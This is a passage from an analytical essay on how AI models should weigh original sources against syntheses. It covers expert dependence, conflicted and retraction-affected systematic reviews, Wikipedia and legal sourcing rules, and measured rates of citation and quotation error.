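The argument for relying on specialists extends beyond medicine. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, considers a layperson who believes something because an expert has good reasons for it. The layperson hasn't done the research, may never be able to, and can't assess the expert's evidence or perhaps even understand it. But the layperson does have evidence that the expert did the necessary work. Hardwig argues that this evidence makes the belief rational, though it adds nothing to the case for the claim itself. Otherwise, he argues, most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and they would become more so as the society learned more.

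Hardwig also thinks that people who insisted on judging everything for themselves would end up with beliefs that were "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". A layperson can raise an objection, but only someone with the expert's training can judge whether it is any good. He concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself.

His main example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, from a series of experiments that cost perhaps $10 million. Physicists spent about 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then searched more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. The example weakens the contrast between originals and syntheses. The paper is a primary source by any definition, but a model that reads it still relies on people whose work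 it can't check, and those people relied on one another.

Whether a model counts as a layperson depends on the question and on how much work it has done. For Hardwig, an expert is someone who has carried out sustained, systematic inquiry into the matter, so a general knowledge of statistics isn't enough. A model that has read six abstracts about a drug is a layperson, but one that has searched the databases, appraised every trial and pooled the results might not be. Researchers have begun to test models on that work.

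Laypeople also need to know whom to trust, and Hardwig grants that they can spot only the more obvious frauds. Checking one expert usually means asking another. A systematic review has an advantage over an expert's bare opinion because its authors state how they searched, what they excluded and who funded them. Even readers who couldn't repeat the work can check that these statements are there.

### Redundant and conflicted reviews

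Hardwig makes an exception to his rule when an expert has an interest in the answer or is acting in bad faith: a layperson may then refuse to defer. He makes another when experts are divided, in which case the layperson should suspend belief or admit to choosing on some non-rational basis. Both situations are common among systematic reviews. In 2016 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis warned of the "mass production of redundant, misleading, and conflicted systematic reviews and meta-analyses". *Definition, harms, and prevention of redundant systematic reviews* (2023) connects that warning with the concern that such reviews aren't useful research, and lists mistrust of reviews among the harms of producing too many.

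A single question can have dozens of reviews. *Managing overlap of primary study results across systematic reviews* (2021) cites a search that found 57 meta-analyses on whether one family of blood thinners prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. All 57 had comprehensive search strategies and assessed the risk of bias. Looser criteria would have yielded more than 100. Telling a model to rely on the review therefore doesn't tell it which one to use. The model also can't settle the question by counting the reviews on each side, because reviews that pool the same trials aren't independent.

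Reviewers' financial ties make the choice harder. Stegenga reports a study by Barnes and Bero (1998) of 106 reviews on passive smoking, of which 39 concluded that it was harmless. Authors with tobacco funding had 88 times the odds of reaching that conclusion. A later study of 124 meta-analyses of drugs for high blood pressure found that favourable conclusions were five times more likely when the reviewer had financial ties to a drug company. Companies may have chosen reviewers who already agreed with them, but readers have reason to be wary either way.

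This is a more serious problem for the case than Stegenga's point about discretion, because a model can defer only if it has somebody to defer to. It can narrow the choice by preferring recent reviews with a published method and no financial ties. If the remaining reviews still disagree, it can compare which trials each one included, but that means going back to the original studies. Reading only the original studies wouldn't avoid conflicts of interest, however, since companies also pay for trials.

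### Retracted trials inside reviews

Anyone who relies on a review also relies on every trial in it. In the VITALITY project, reported in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when some of those trials are unsound. They identified 1,330 retracted randomised trials, about 71 percent of which had problems with their data, and found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled at least one of them. They rebuilt the reviews' meta-analyses from the published figures, kept the 3,902 they could reproduce almost exactly, and recalculated the results without the retracted trials.

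Among meta-analyses that contained a retracted trial, the pooled effect changed direction in 8.4 percent, gained or lost statistical significance in 16.0 percent, and changed in size by more than half in 15.7 percent. These rates can't be generalized to all meta-analyses.

A pooled result can also lose significance when the estimate changes little. If trial A in the earlier example were retracted, the pooled estimate would move only from −0.25 to −0.225, but $z$ would fall to −1.59. Removing a sound trial of the same size could have the same effect, so part of the 16 percent probably reflects the loss of patients rather than the removal of bad data. A change of direction is harder to dismiss. In a 2006 review of drugs against nausea after surgery, 19 trials together showed that patients were 36 percent more likely to feel sick on droperidol than on granisetron. Sixteen of those trials were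 later retracted, and the remaining three showed no clear difference. The review had also pooled eight trials on whether droperidol causes dizziness, none of which remained after the retractions.

Errors of this kind also spread up the 6S layers. Xu and colleagues found 68 reviews whose conclusions the retracted trials had seriously distorted, and 157 guideline documents that used evidence from those reviews. A clinician who starts near the top, as the 6S model recommends, would find the error in a guideline with no sign of its source. Many reviewers could have avoided the error, since 38 percent of the 847 reviews appeared after at least one of their trials had been retracted. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026) reports that only 5 percent of reviews were corrected after a retraction.

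A model that went straight to the trials could be misled just as badly, because a retracted report often stays online and reads like any other. Checking each trial against a list of retractions protects the reader. Xu and colleagues want reviewers to do this before they publish, but accept that people who use the review must check for later retractions themselves, at least until someone updates it. Few doctors have time for that. A model could look up forty trials in a retraction database with little effort, provided that it opens the full review, which lists the included trials, and not just the abstract. The check matters most for small reviews, because the odds of changing direction were 2.63 times as high for meta-analyses of ten studies as for those of twenty or more.

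### Reviews as a lens

Murad and colleagues accept much of the criticism of reviews and redraw the pyramid in response. They make the lines between study designs wavy, since a good cohort study can be better evidence than a poor trial. They also remove systematic reviews from the top and make them a lens through which a reader looks at the studies below.

A meta-analysis pooled 112 case series on patients with a torn thoracic aorta. Death rates were 9 percent after a repair from inside the blood vessel, 19 percent after open surgery and 46 percent without an operation. The traditional evidence pyramid ranks this study at the top because it is a meta-analysis. But surgeons may well have declined to operate on the patients least likely to survive, and pooling the studies wouldn't remove that bias. The American Heart Association gave all meta-analyses its top grade, level A. When researchers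 reassessed level A evidence with GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of evidence, their ratings ranged from high to very low.

On this view, the reader first checks whether the reviewers searched thoroughly and selected studies carefully, then judges how much certainty the studies allow. A rule to prefer systematic reviews covers neither step. The model would also have to find out what kind of studies a review contains and report how certain the evidence is.

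This is a good answer to Stegenga's complaint that meta-analysis doesn't deserve its place at the top, because Murad and colleagues no longer put it there. It helps less when several reviews of the same trials disagree, since the reader still has to choose between them. Murad and colleagues concede that treating reviews as tools for viewing evidence may undervalue them as a means of discovery, because pooling can reveal a side effect that no single study had demonstrated. They cite a 2007 meta-analysis that linked the diabetes drug rosiglitazone to heart attacks. In such cases, a model that read each trial separately could report all of them correctly and still miss the danger.

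## The case for matching the source to the claim

The best kind of source for a treaty's wording is a poor kind for a drug's effect, and vice versa. People who hold the third view conclude that no fixed ranking of sources is right, and that a model should identify the kind of claim it is making before choosing a source.

Some AI researchers use a fixed ranking. *DUET* (2026), a paper on agents that solve tasks and agents that grade them, lets a research agent use a secondary source "only when no primary one is retrievable" and tells it to treat that source as lower-confidence. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026), a test for deep research agents, puts primary sources in its top tier, which holds 61 percent of the source records behind its 100 tasks. The instructions in *DUET* are largely about figures in official filings, and the ranking is sensible for those. But an agent that applied it to claims about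 a drug would treat a systematic review as less reliable than any single trial included in it.

### Wikipedia's two sets of rules

Wikipedia probably has the most developed written rules for matching sources to claims. Under its no original research policy, an editor may use a primary source only for a plain description that any educated person could check against it without specialist knowledge. An article about a novel can cite the novel for its plot, and an article about a musician can cite the record label for a track listing. An editor who wants to interpret the novel needs a reliable secondary source. But under the policy, a primary source is generally the best source for its own contents, even over someone else's summary.

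Editors also may not combine two sources to reach a conclusion that neither one states. The policy gives the example of a sentence that puts the United Nations' aim of keeping the peace next to the 160 wars since its founding, which implies that the UN has failed. Writing "only 160 wars" would imply that it has succeeded. Editors may do simple arithmetic, such as working out somebody's age, but pooling the results of forty trials would break the rule.

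The rules for medical claims are stricter. Wikipedia's medical sourcing guideline, *Identifying reliable sources (medicine)*, as it stood in 2020, tells editors to rely on reviews, textbooks and the guidelines of expert bodies, and generally to leave out single studies. It notes that early research often fails to hold up. In 2012, for instance, scientists at the drug company Amgen reported that they could replicate only six of 53 high-impact publications. Editors should also look for newer reviews once a review is about five years old. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors, still described the rule similarly this January.

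The guideline also shows how wording should change with the source. When editors had only one large trial of vitamin E and selenium, they were to write that a study published in 2010 had found that neither supplement reduced the risk of prostate cancer. Once reviews had appeared, they could write simply that neither supplement reduces the risk. So a model that can find only a trial can still use it, as long as it claims no more than the trial found.

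A chatbot can't adopt these rules unchanged. Under the guideline, editors should remove a claim if no review of its subject appears within a reasonable time. An encyclopedia can do without the claim, but a patient who asks a chatbot about last month's trial needs some kind of answer.

### Start from the treatise, cite the statute

Lawyers use both primary and secondary sources, but at different stages. Chapman Law Library advises anyone with a question about legal rights and duties to "Start with a treatise!" A treatise supplies the vocabulary for a search and leads to the relevant statutes and cases. Georgetown Law Library's *Secondary Sources Research Guide* adds that secondary sources often explain an area of law more thoroughly than a single case or statute would. In written work, Fordham Law Library's *Secondary Sources* tells students to always cite the primary source and never quote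 or cite the secondary one. William & Mary Law School's *Legal Practice Handout* is less strict and lets them cite secondary sources as persuasive authority.

This practice only works if the lawyer reads the statute before citing it. Boston College Law Library also tells researchers to look up each primary source in a citator, a database that shows whether it is still good law. Skipping these steps is now a familiar problem with AI. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a federal court reviewed filings this October whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The paper also cites a public tracker of court matters involving AI hallucinations, which had 2,203 entries, 1,264 of them from this year.

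In American courts, whether a lawyer needs an original document depends on the claim. Rule 1002 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the original to prove what a document says. The committee notes printed with *Rule 1002. Requirement of the Original* in the U.S. Code (2015) explain that the rule applies only when someone is trying to prove the contents. A witness can testify, without producing the receipt, that a customer paid. But a lawyer who wants to use the receipt to prove the payment must produce the receipt itself.

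### Five kinds of claim

A model needs to make similar distinctions within a single topic. Suppose a city has banned smoking in bars, and a user asks about the ban. The answer might contain five kinds of claims.

| Kind of claim | Example | Source that fits |
|---|---|---|
| What a document says | The ordinance exempts outdoor terraces | The ordinance, in the version now in force |
| What happened | Fewer people went to hospital with heart attacks the next year | The hospitals' admission records |
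| What caused it | The ban prevented heart attacks | A systematic review of bans in many cities |
| What it means | The exemption covers rooftop bars | A court decision or, if there is none, a treatise |
| What experts think | Most cardiologists support such bans | A survey of cardiologists |

For claims about what happened, the best source is someone who was in a position to know, and a single document can be first-hand for one claim and second-hand for another. The New England Historic Genealogical Society's *Virtual Genealogical Skills Bootcamp* (2023) gives the example of a twentieth-century death certificate, which is first-hand information on the date of death but second-hand on the date of birth. If the records conflict, a historian's comparison of them is more useful than any single record.

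It is easy to confuse what experts think with the facts they are discussing. In *FactAppeal* (2025), a project on how news articles use sources, annotators separate sentences that only report somebody's words from sentences that invoke the speaker as a reason to believe a fact. "The mayor said the ban had saved lives" can be checked against a recording of the mayor. "The ban has saved lives, according to the mayor" depends on whether the mayor is right, so a model should look for a better source. Conversely, a review may show that bans work without showing how many cardiologists support them.

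The right source for an interpretation depends partly on who is writing. *Traceable Scholarship* (Jing, 2026) proposes rules for scholars who use AI in the humanities. Under these rules, the claim that Kant divided humankind into several races in a given text must be traceable to the text, edition and page. The claim that his racial classification conflicts with his universal history must rest on several passages and set out the inference and possible counter-examples. A claim about what people ought to do needs public argument and doesn't have to correspond to any one page. Jing lets scholars build an interpretation from the originals because interpreting is their job, whereas Wikipedia forbids its editors to do this. A model can be in either position. If a student wants help with an essay on Kant, the model can offer its own reading and point to the passages, but if the student asks how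 scholars read Kant, it has to find their work.

### Comparing the chances of error

The choice between an original and a synthesis can be put as a comparison of two risks. Let $m$ be the chance that the model misreads the originals, in the broad sense of drawing a wrong answer from the ones it has found. Let $w$, $b$ and $d$ be the chances that a synthesis leads to a wrong answer because its authors made a mistake, because they were biased, or because it is out of date. If these three faults are independent, the model should prefer the original when

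$$m < 1 - (1-w)(1-b)(1-d)$$

The numbers below are invented and serve only as an illustration.

| | A statute's wording | A drug's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the originals ($m$) | 2% | 35% |
| Mistake in the synthesis ($w$) | 2% | 8% |
| Bias in the synthesis ($b$) | 1% | 10% |
| Synthesis out of date ($d$) | 10% | 5% |
| Combined risk of the synthesis | 12.7% | 21.3% |
| Better choice | The original | The synthesis |

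A statute is easy to quote correctly, and the main danger with a treatise is that the legislature has amended the law since the author wrote. For the drug, $m$ is high because the model would have to find and weigh all the trials. But if the review is so old that $d$ is 30 percent, its combined risk rises to 42 percent and the trials become the better choice, though a newer review would be better still.

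The formula leaves out the chance that the model also misreads the synthesis. If that chance is 5 percent, the risk for the drug rises from 21.3 to 25.3 percent, which doesn't change the choice here but could in a closer case. Nobody knows the true values for most questions, so the formula is mainly useful as a list of things to check.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) found errors both in a secondary synthesis and in an AI tool's reading of the primary sources. Each year, attorneys at the US Department of Labor spend over six months compiling the states' unemployment insurance laws into comparison tables. The researchers turned the tables into 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a state had a certain provision, and put them to AI tools. Answers from STARA, a research tool that reads the statutes, matched the tables 83 percent of the time. In 181 cases STARA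 reported a provision that the attorneys had not listed, and the researchers checked the statutes and found that it was right in 135 of them. With those answers counted as correct, its accuracy was 92 percent.

So the attorneys' careful synthesis was wrong on at least 135 questions, or about 8 percent, and STARA, a specialised tool that reads originals, was also wrong on about 8 percent. Other tools did far worse. Lexis+ AI scored 64 percent and Westlaw AI 58 percent against the uncorrected tables, and only five of the 47 extra provisions that Westlaw AI reported on three of the topics were real. A user with one of those tools would do better to trust the attorneys. The researchers, some of whom had helped to develop STARA, corrected only its score, but they checked each disputed provision against the statutes. The value of $m$ evidently depends on the reader as well as the document, so a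 developer would need to measure it for each tool.

### Mixed sentences and misjudged claims

Sentences often contain more than one kind of claim. Wikipedia's medical guideline gives the example of the imaginary Dr Foster's Magic Purple Pills, packaged one to a box "as no-one ever manages to swallow a second one". An ordinary source is enough for the packaging, but the reason for it is a medical claim and needs a medical source. A model can split such a sentence and find a source for each claim. This takes more searching, and a model that doesn't notice the second claim will cite only a source for the first.

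A model can also misidentify the kind of claim the user needs. Michigan's code still contains a formula that sets weekly unemployment benefits at 67 percent of average after-tax wages, but it applies only to benefit years that began before October 2000. A model that treats "How does Michigan calculate benefits?" as a question about the code's wording could quote the formula exactly and give an answer about 25 years out of date. In some states, including Utah and Oregon, the rule on whether claimants may look only for part-time work is in regulations or policy documents, so the statute doesn't contain the answer.

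*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) describes a more dangerous case. A user has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A model finds a real rule that gives 30 days, cites it accurately and says yes. But the next part of the rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The user needed to know which provision applied to them, and an accurate citation of the first one didn't tell them that.

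People disagree about the categories too. Wikipedia's medical guideline lists the position statements of expert bodies among the ideal sources. The Wikipedia essay *Frequently misinterpreted sourcing policy* calls this a blatant error, because such statements are press releases and often political. The essay accepts that a statement from the US Food and Drug Administration is a good source for the agency's stance, and can be a secondary source for facts if the agency shows where it got them. Another essay, *Verifying different types of statement*, has a category for facts so plain that almost any source will do. Its example is that a US quarter is one inch across, but the actual diameter is 0.955 inches.

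Matching can help even if a model often misjudges which source suits a question. Suppose, with the invented numbers above, that half of a model's questions are about statutes' wording and half are about drugs' effects. It would be wrong 18.5 percent of the time if it always used originals, 17.0 percent if it always used syntheses, and 11.7 percent if it matched perfectly. It would have to misjudge about 44 percent of the questions before matching did worse than always using syntheses. For a medical chatbot with nine questions in ten about drugs' effects, that threshold falls to about 8 percent, because always using syntheses already gives it the better source for most questions. This suggests that matching is most valuable for general assistants, while a tool for one narrow task may do just as well with a fixed ranking.

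### Auditing a flexible rule

An auditor can check a fixed ranking with a short program. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025), a study of political answers, counted a citation as primary if its web domain belonged to the party the question was about. A flexible rule requires the auditor to decide what kind of claim each sentence makes and whether the source fits it. It also makes bad choices easier to excuse, because a developer can defend almost any source by redescribing the claim. Wikipedia leaves hard cases to "good editorial judgment and common sense" and to discussion among editors, but a chatbot usually answers without any such discussion.

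Taranukhin and Shwartz propose a written record instead. For each claim that could affect what the user does, an annotator notes the source, its legal status, the jurisdiction and the date, then labels how far the source supports the claim. "Partial", for example, means the source supports only a narrower claim, as the 30-day rule does in the appeal case. "No address" means the source covers the topic but not the specific point. They tried the scheme on 42 pairs of claims and sources from 18 short answers. They had written the answers themselves to be difficult, so the trial shows how the labels would work but not how often real systems fail. The scheme is also expensive because they want a legally trained reviewer to check which claims matter, and experts to confirm an AI judge's labels for high-risk claims.

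### Citing both

A model can make the choice visible more simply by citing both sources and saying what each one supports. It could link the ordinance for the exemption and a review for the effect on heart attacks. *Frequently misinterpreted sourcing policy* calls citing both a good secondary source and the original research the best current practice on technical topics, because non-experts can understand the secondary source and specialists want the details in the original. But it holds that the original alone is never enough to support an interpretation or a synthesis.

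Rule 1006, reprinted in the University of Iowa's *Article X. Contents of Writings, Recordings, and Photographs (Rules 1001-1008)*, lets a party in court prove the contents of a large set of documents with a summary or chart if the court can't conveniently examine them all. The party must make the originals available to the other side, who can then look for mistakes. A model that cites a review and links to the trials behind it lets its users check the review in the same way.

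Citing both a primary and a secondary source helps less if the model has read only one and added the other for show. Jing uses the term "hallucination laundering" for adding sources to a finished text without checking that they fit.

The two sources may also disagree. Suppose a review found that a drug works, and a large trial published afterwards found that it doesn't. Under Wikipedia's medical guideline, editors shouldn't use a single study to contradict a review, though they may present the two together. A model could likewise present both to a patient who has to decide this week. It could give the review's conclusion and how certain the reviewers were, then add that a large trial published after the review found no benefit.

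## How much is lost when one text reports another

People who favor primary sources assume that retelling adds error, while those who favor synthesis assume that a good secondary source loses little that matters. Researchers have measured the loss, mostly in medicine, by checking statements in journal articles against the sources those articles cite. They call a mismatch in content a quotation error, even if the author paraphrased, but they don't count misspelled names or wrong page numbers.

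### Quotation errors in medical journals

Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, pooled 28 of these studies and estimated that about a quarter of references contained errors. Roughly half of the errors were major, meaning the source did not support the statement at all. Baethge and Jergas (2025) updated the analysis in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*. Their example of a major error is an article that described memory span as intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. In a minor error, an author wrote "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

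| | 2015 analysis | 2025 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 28 | 46 |
| Sample | 7,321 references | 32,074 quotations |
| Any error (95% confidence interval) | 25.4% (19.5 to 32.4) | 16.9% (14.1 to 20.0) |
| Major errors | 11.9% | 8.0% |
| Minor errors | 11.5% | 7.8% |

The lower figures reflect a change in method and don't mean that authors have become more careful. An article cites each of its references 1.56 times on average, but many of the older studies divided the number of errors by the number of references instead of the number of quotations. Ten errors among 40 references look like a rate of 25 percent, but if the article cites those references 62 times, the rate is 16 percent. For the update, Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of quotations wherever a study had not reported it. When they did the same for the original 28 studies, the rate fell from 25.4 to 17.0 percent. Neither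 analysis found a trend over time, and the second covers quotations published from 1984 to 2022. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, got 14.5 percent with a similar correction.

The correction may be too large, since the error rate was 21.5 percent in the 24 studies that needed no estimate and 12.7 percent in the other 22. But many researchers count citing a review for an original paper's finding as an error, even if the finding is correct. These secondary quotations made up 5.3 percent of quotations in the studies that reported them, so the share of statements that misreport something is probably below 17 percent. The figure for major errors is safer to use, because the only study that tested agreement between raters found it was poor for minor errors.

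Baethge and Jergas also calculate that a new study could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5 to 46 percent. Choosing prestigious journals would help a model very little, because a journal's impact factor is only weakly linked to its accuracy. Other fields have the same problem. *Telephone Games*, a case study of a measure that psychologists adopted without checking its origins, cites a sample of 3,347 claims about earlier research, 9.5 percent of which completely mischaracterized the findings.

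Some authors misread a source, and others probably cite papers they haven't read. Software can also cause citation errors. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) includes the case of a paper that thousands of unrelated studies cited because of an error in the DOI system, which gives publications permanent links.

### From paper to press release to news story

Health news is often two steps removed from the research, because many reporters work from a university's press release instead of the paper. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, along with the papers they described and 668 related news stories. It looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice more direct than any in the paper, research on animals or cells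 applied to people, and causal language about a correlation, as when a paper reports that stressed people drink more wine and the news story says that wine causes stress.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the release had it | News stories with it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Correlation reported as cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
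| Animal or cell research applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists seem to have copied most of the exaggeration from university press releases. Sumner and colleagues caution that their study is observational, so the press officer and the reporter might each have independently overstated a paper that was easy to exaggerate. They also measured exaggeration only against the paper, and some papers overstate their own results. They found no good evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that the share of releases with overstated causal claims fell from 28 percent in 2014 to 13 percent in 2015, after Sumner's study appeared, though the drop may have had other causes. The association between releases and news remained strong.

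A model could easily mistake such a press release for a primary source on the findings, because it comes from the institution that did the research. A model instructed to trust university websites would accept it.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose that each author works only from the previous text, and that each retelling keeps a claim intact with probability $p$. The probability that the claim survives $n$ retellings is then

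$$P(\text{intact after } n \text{ retellings}) = p^n$$

An error rate of 17 percent gives $p = 0.83$, so the claim would have a $0.83^3 \approx 0.57$ chance of being intact after three retellings. The result depends heavily on the error rate, and the table includes both ends of the range that Baethge and Jergas consider plausible for a new study.

| Error rate per retelling | Intact after 1 | After 3 | After 5 |
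|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (low end of the range) | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 8% (major errors only) | 92% | 78% | 66% |
| 17% (all errors) | 83% | 57% | 39% |
| 46% (high end of the range) | 54% | 16% | 5% |

A model that answers from the last text in the chain adds one more retelling, with an error rate of its own.

The formula assumes, not quite correctly, that retellings are independent and equally likely to introduce an error, and that nobody corrects a mistake. Some claims are much easier to get wrong than others. *Bibliometric Analysis and a Call for Increased Rigor in Citing Scientific Literature* reports that authors miscited one paper on folic acid and birth defects 70 percent of the time, but 19 other papers from the same laboratory only 12.3 percent of the time. Suppose that half of all claims are easy, with $p = 0.98$, and half are hard, with $p = 0.68$, so that the average is still 0.83.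 After three retellings, 94 percent of the easy claims and 31 percent of the hard ones would be intact, or about 63 percent overall. The simple formula therefore slightly underestimates how many claims survive overall, but greatly overestimates how many hard ones do.

One author's mistake can also affect later authors who cite the original. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025) describes an automated comparison of 13 million pairs of sentences from citing and cited papers. When a paper had reported a claim unfaithfully, later papers that cited both it and the original were even less faithful to the original. A citation to the original is therefore weak evidence that the author took the claim from there. Similarly, three papers that agree on what a study found may all have taken their wording from the first of them.

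Mistakes sometimes disappear when one text reports another. In Sumner's data, 19 percent of the news stories that followed a press release with an exaggerated causal claim did not repeat the exaggeration, perhaps because the reporter had read the paper or was more cautious.

A good summary can help the next writer. In the experiment in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019), some paid online workers shortened medical abstracts in several steps, with each step starting from the previous summary. Others cut the original abstract to the final length in one step. Working in several steps distorted the text more overall, and the conclusion, the part most readers want, suffered the most. But when the intermediate summaries were of high quality, the final versions were less distorted than those made directly from the original. This is evidence that an extra step does not always make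 a text worse, though the summaries were short and written by non-specialists, so the result may not hold for experts or models.

### How citation alone can establish a belief

A literature can also mislead when most of its citations are accurate. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Steven Greenberg (2009) traced one belief through medical journals. Beta amyloid is a protein known for its role in damaging the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Many specialists believed that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, muscle fibres also produce beta amyloid and are injured by it. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed this belief and mapped the 675 citations they used to support their statements about it.

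**Citation bias.** Greenberg compared four influential papers whose data supported the belief with six whose data weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Three independent laboratories, whose papers were among the other six, examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the rest, although a typical sample contains thousands. Yet the four supportive papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to these ten. Authors ignored the critical results without refuting them. So did the laboratory behind the supportive papers, even though it had produced two of the critical ones.

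**Amplification.** Authors then cited reviews that contained no new data but cited the supportive papers. Greenberg counted every chain of citations linking one paper to another and found about 220,000 supportive chains by 2007, against 28 critical ones. Four reviews by one research group were part of 95 percent of the supportive chains. A newcomer would have seen a large literature in agreement, most of which was based on the same few experiments.

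Some statements also became stronger as authors repeated them. One paper suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it when stating as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Of the 37 citations for claims about this timing, nine were to papers that did not discuss it. Another group found no amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited this result as confirmation of the belief.

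Greenberg then tested how much the bias mattered. He scored each paper's authority from the pattern of citations, much as many search engines score web pages from links. The ten highest-scoring papers all expressed the belief. When he altered the map so that every supportive statement also cited the critical data available at the time, five of the six neglected papers became authorities too.

His study concerns one belief, which he chose for its importance to patients, so it can't show how common the problem is. He didn't test the belief experimentally, and other readers might classify some of the statements differently.

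A simple rule to open the original works poorly in this case. A model that traced a review's claim to its source would usually have reached one of the four supportive papers and found it correctly reported. To discover the problem, the model would have had to search for every study of the question, as systematic reviewers do.

### The decimal point in the spinach

Many people have heard that spinach owes its reputation for iron to a misplaced decimal point. Ole Bjørn Rekdal investigated the story in *Academic urban legends* (2014). According to the Chartered College of Teaching's *This is the new myth*, he started from an article by Larsson, who credited Hamblin with exposing the error and dated the error to the 1930s. When Rekdal looked up Hamblin's 1981 article in the British Medical Journal, he found that Hamblin had dated the error to the 1890s, credited German chemists with discovering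 it in the 1930s, and given no references.

A forum post by skybrian, *Academic urban legends about spinach and iron*, quotes Rekdal's account of how a tentative claim came to be stated as fact. Bender first wrote only that there "appears to have been" such an error. Hamblin then stated it as fact. In 1982 Bender did too, and moved the date back to about 1870, again without a reference. The criminologist Mike Sutton searched for the original mistake in 2010 and found no record of it, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2014). He thought the inflated figures more likely came from contaminated samples or from confusing dried spinach with fresh.

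Larsson and Hamblin were both criticizing careless science when they repeated the story. They were right that spinach is not an especially good source of iron, but they had no evidence for their explanation of the mistake. Readers probably don't think to check a writer who is correcting someone else. Rekdal adds that when academics copy one another's references, a single account starts to look like several independent ones, as with the medieval chroniclers who copied one report of a fire.

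Papers that correct a mistake can also end up being cited in support of it. Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, examined 613 articles that cited three papers exposing scientific myths. Of these articles, 468 affirmed the myth and only 40 rejected it. A model that judged a claim by the number of papers discussing it would count the exposing papers, and most of the articles citing them, as evidence for the myth.

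Another of Rekdal's examples supports checking the original. In 2005 the botanist David Bellamy wrote to New Scientist that 555 of 625 monitored glaciers were growing. Science Norway's *Junk science and urban legends in academic journals* explains that he took the figure from a website, which put the share at 55 percent, or about 344 glaciers. Bellamy had apparently typed a 5 instead of a percent sign. The website attributed its figure to an article in Science that did not exist, so anyone who tried to open it would have found the problem within minutes.

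### Casual retelling and methodical synthesis

Most of this evidence concerns casual retelling, where an author cites a source to support a point or a reporter rewrites a press release. Baethge and Jergas note that researchers have mostly checked quotations in ordinary research articles and rarely in reviews. A model that finds a claim in a news story or a paper's introduction therefore has good reason to open the source before repeating it.

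The rates don't carry over directly to a systematic review. Its authors go back to the trial reports, so each trial is one step away from the review regardless of how many other people have retold it. Mistakes in copying also matter less when the result is an average. Suppose that reviewers give 40 trials equal weight and copy seven of them wrongly, about 17 percent, each time overstating the effect by 0.10. The pooled estimate would be off by

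$$\frac{7}{40} \times 0.10 = 0.0175$$

and by less if some of the mistakes went the other way. One large mistake in a heavily weighted trial could do more harm than this.

There is little evidence on how often reviewers copy figures wrongly. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, a search for such evidence, found only four studies that had measured the rate. The error rate for ordinary citations is a poor substitute, because careful reviewers use safeguards that most authors lack. Baethge and Jergas, for example, had two people record each study's results independently. But in the background and discussion sections of a review, reviewers cite other work as any author does and could easily make the same mistakes.

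A synthesis can also report every source correctly and still give a misleading number. The quotation error rate calculated from the first 28 studies fell from 25.4 to 17.0 percent because of a better denominator, so a reader could have checked all 28 against the 2015 analysis without noticing anything wrong. Stegenga criticises choices like that of the denominator in meta-analyses. Such choices, retracted trials and conflicts of interest are better reasons to doubt a systematic review than the rate of quotation errors.

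A paper with "review" in its title isn't necessarily a methodical synthesis. The reviews that passed on the belief about amyloid left out critical data that reviewers would probably have found if they had searched for every study by a stated method. A model can check whether a review describes such a search. It also needs to open the review itself, because a news story about a systematic review is as much a casual retelling as one about a single trial.

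## When original documents mislead their readers

Readers of an original document avoid other people's mistakes in retelling it, but they can still form a false belief, even when the document is genuine and the quotation exact. Historians guard against this through internal criticism, in which they ask what an author meant, believed and could have known. Readers in other fields need other kinds of knowledge as well.

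### Spin in trial reports

Before a trial starts, researchers normally name a primary outcome, the measure by which they will judge the treatment. *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron et al., 2010) examines what authors write when the treatment shows no significant benefit on that measure. Of 616 reports of randomised trials published in December 2006, it covers the 72 that had a clearly identified primary outcome and a non-significant result. Two readers checked each report for spin, defined as reporting that highlights a benefit despite the non-significant result, or that distracts from the result, whatever the authors' motive.

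| Part of the report | Reports with spin, out of 72 |
|---|---|
| Title | 13 (18%) |
| Abstract: results | 27 (38%) |
| Abstract: conclusions | 42 (58%) |
| Main text: results | 21 (29%) |
| Main text: discussion | 31 (43%) |
| Main text: conclusions | 36 (50%) |

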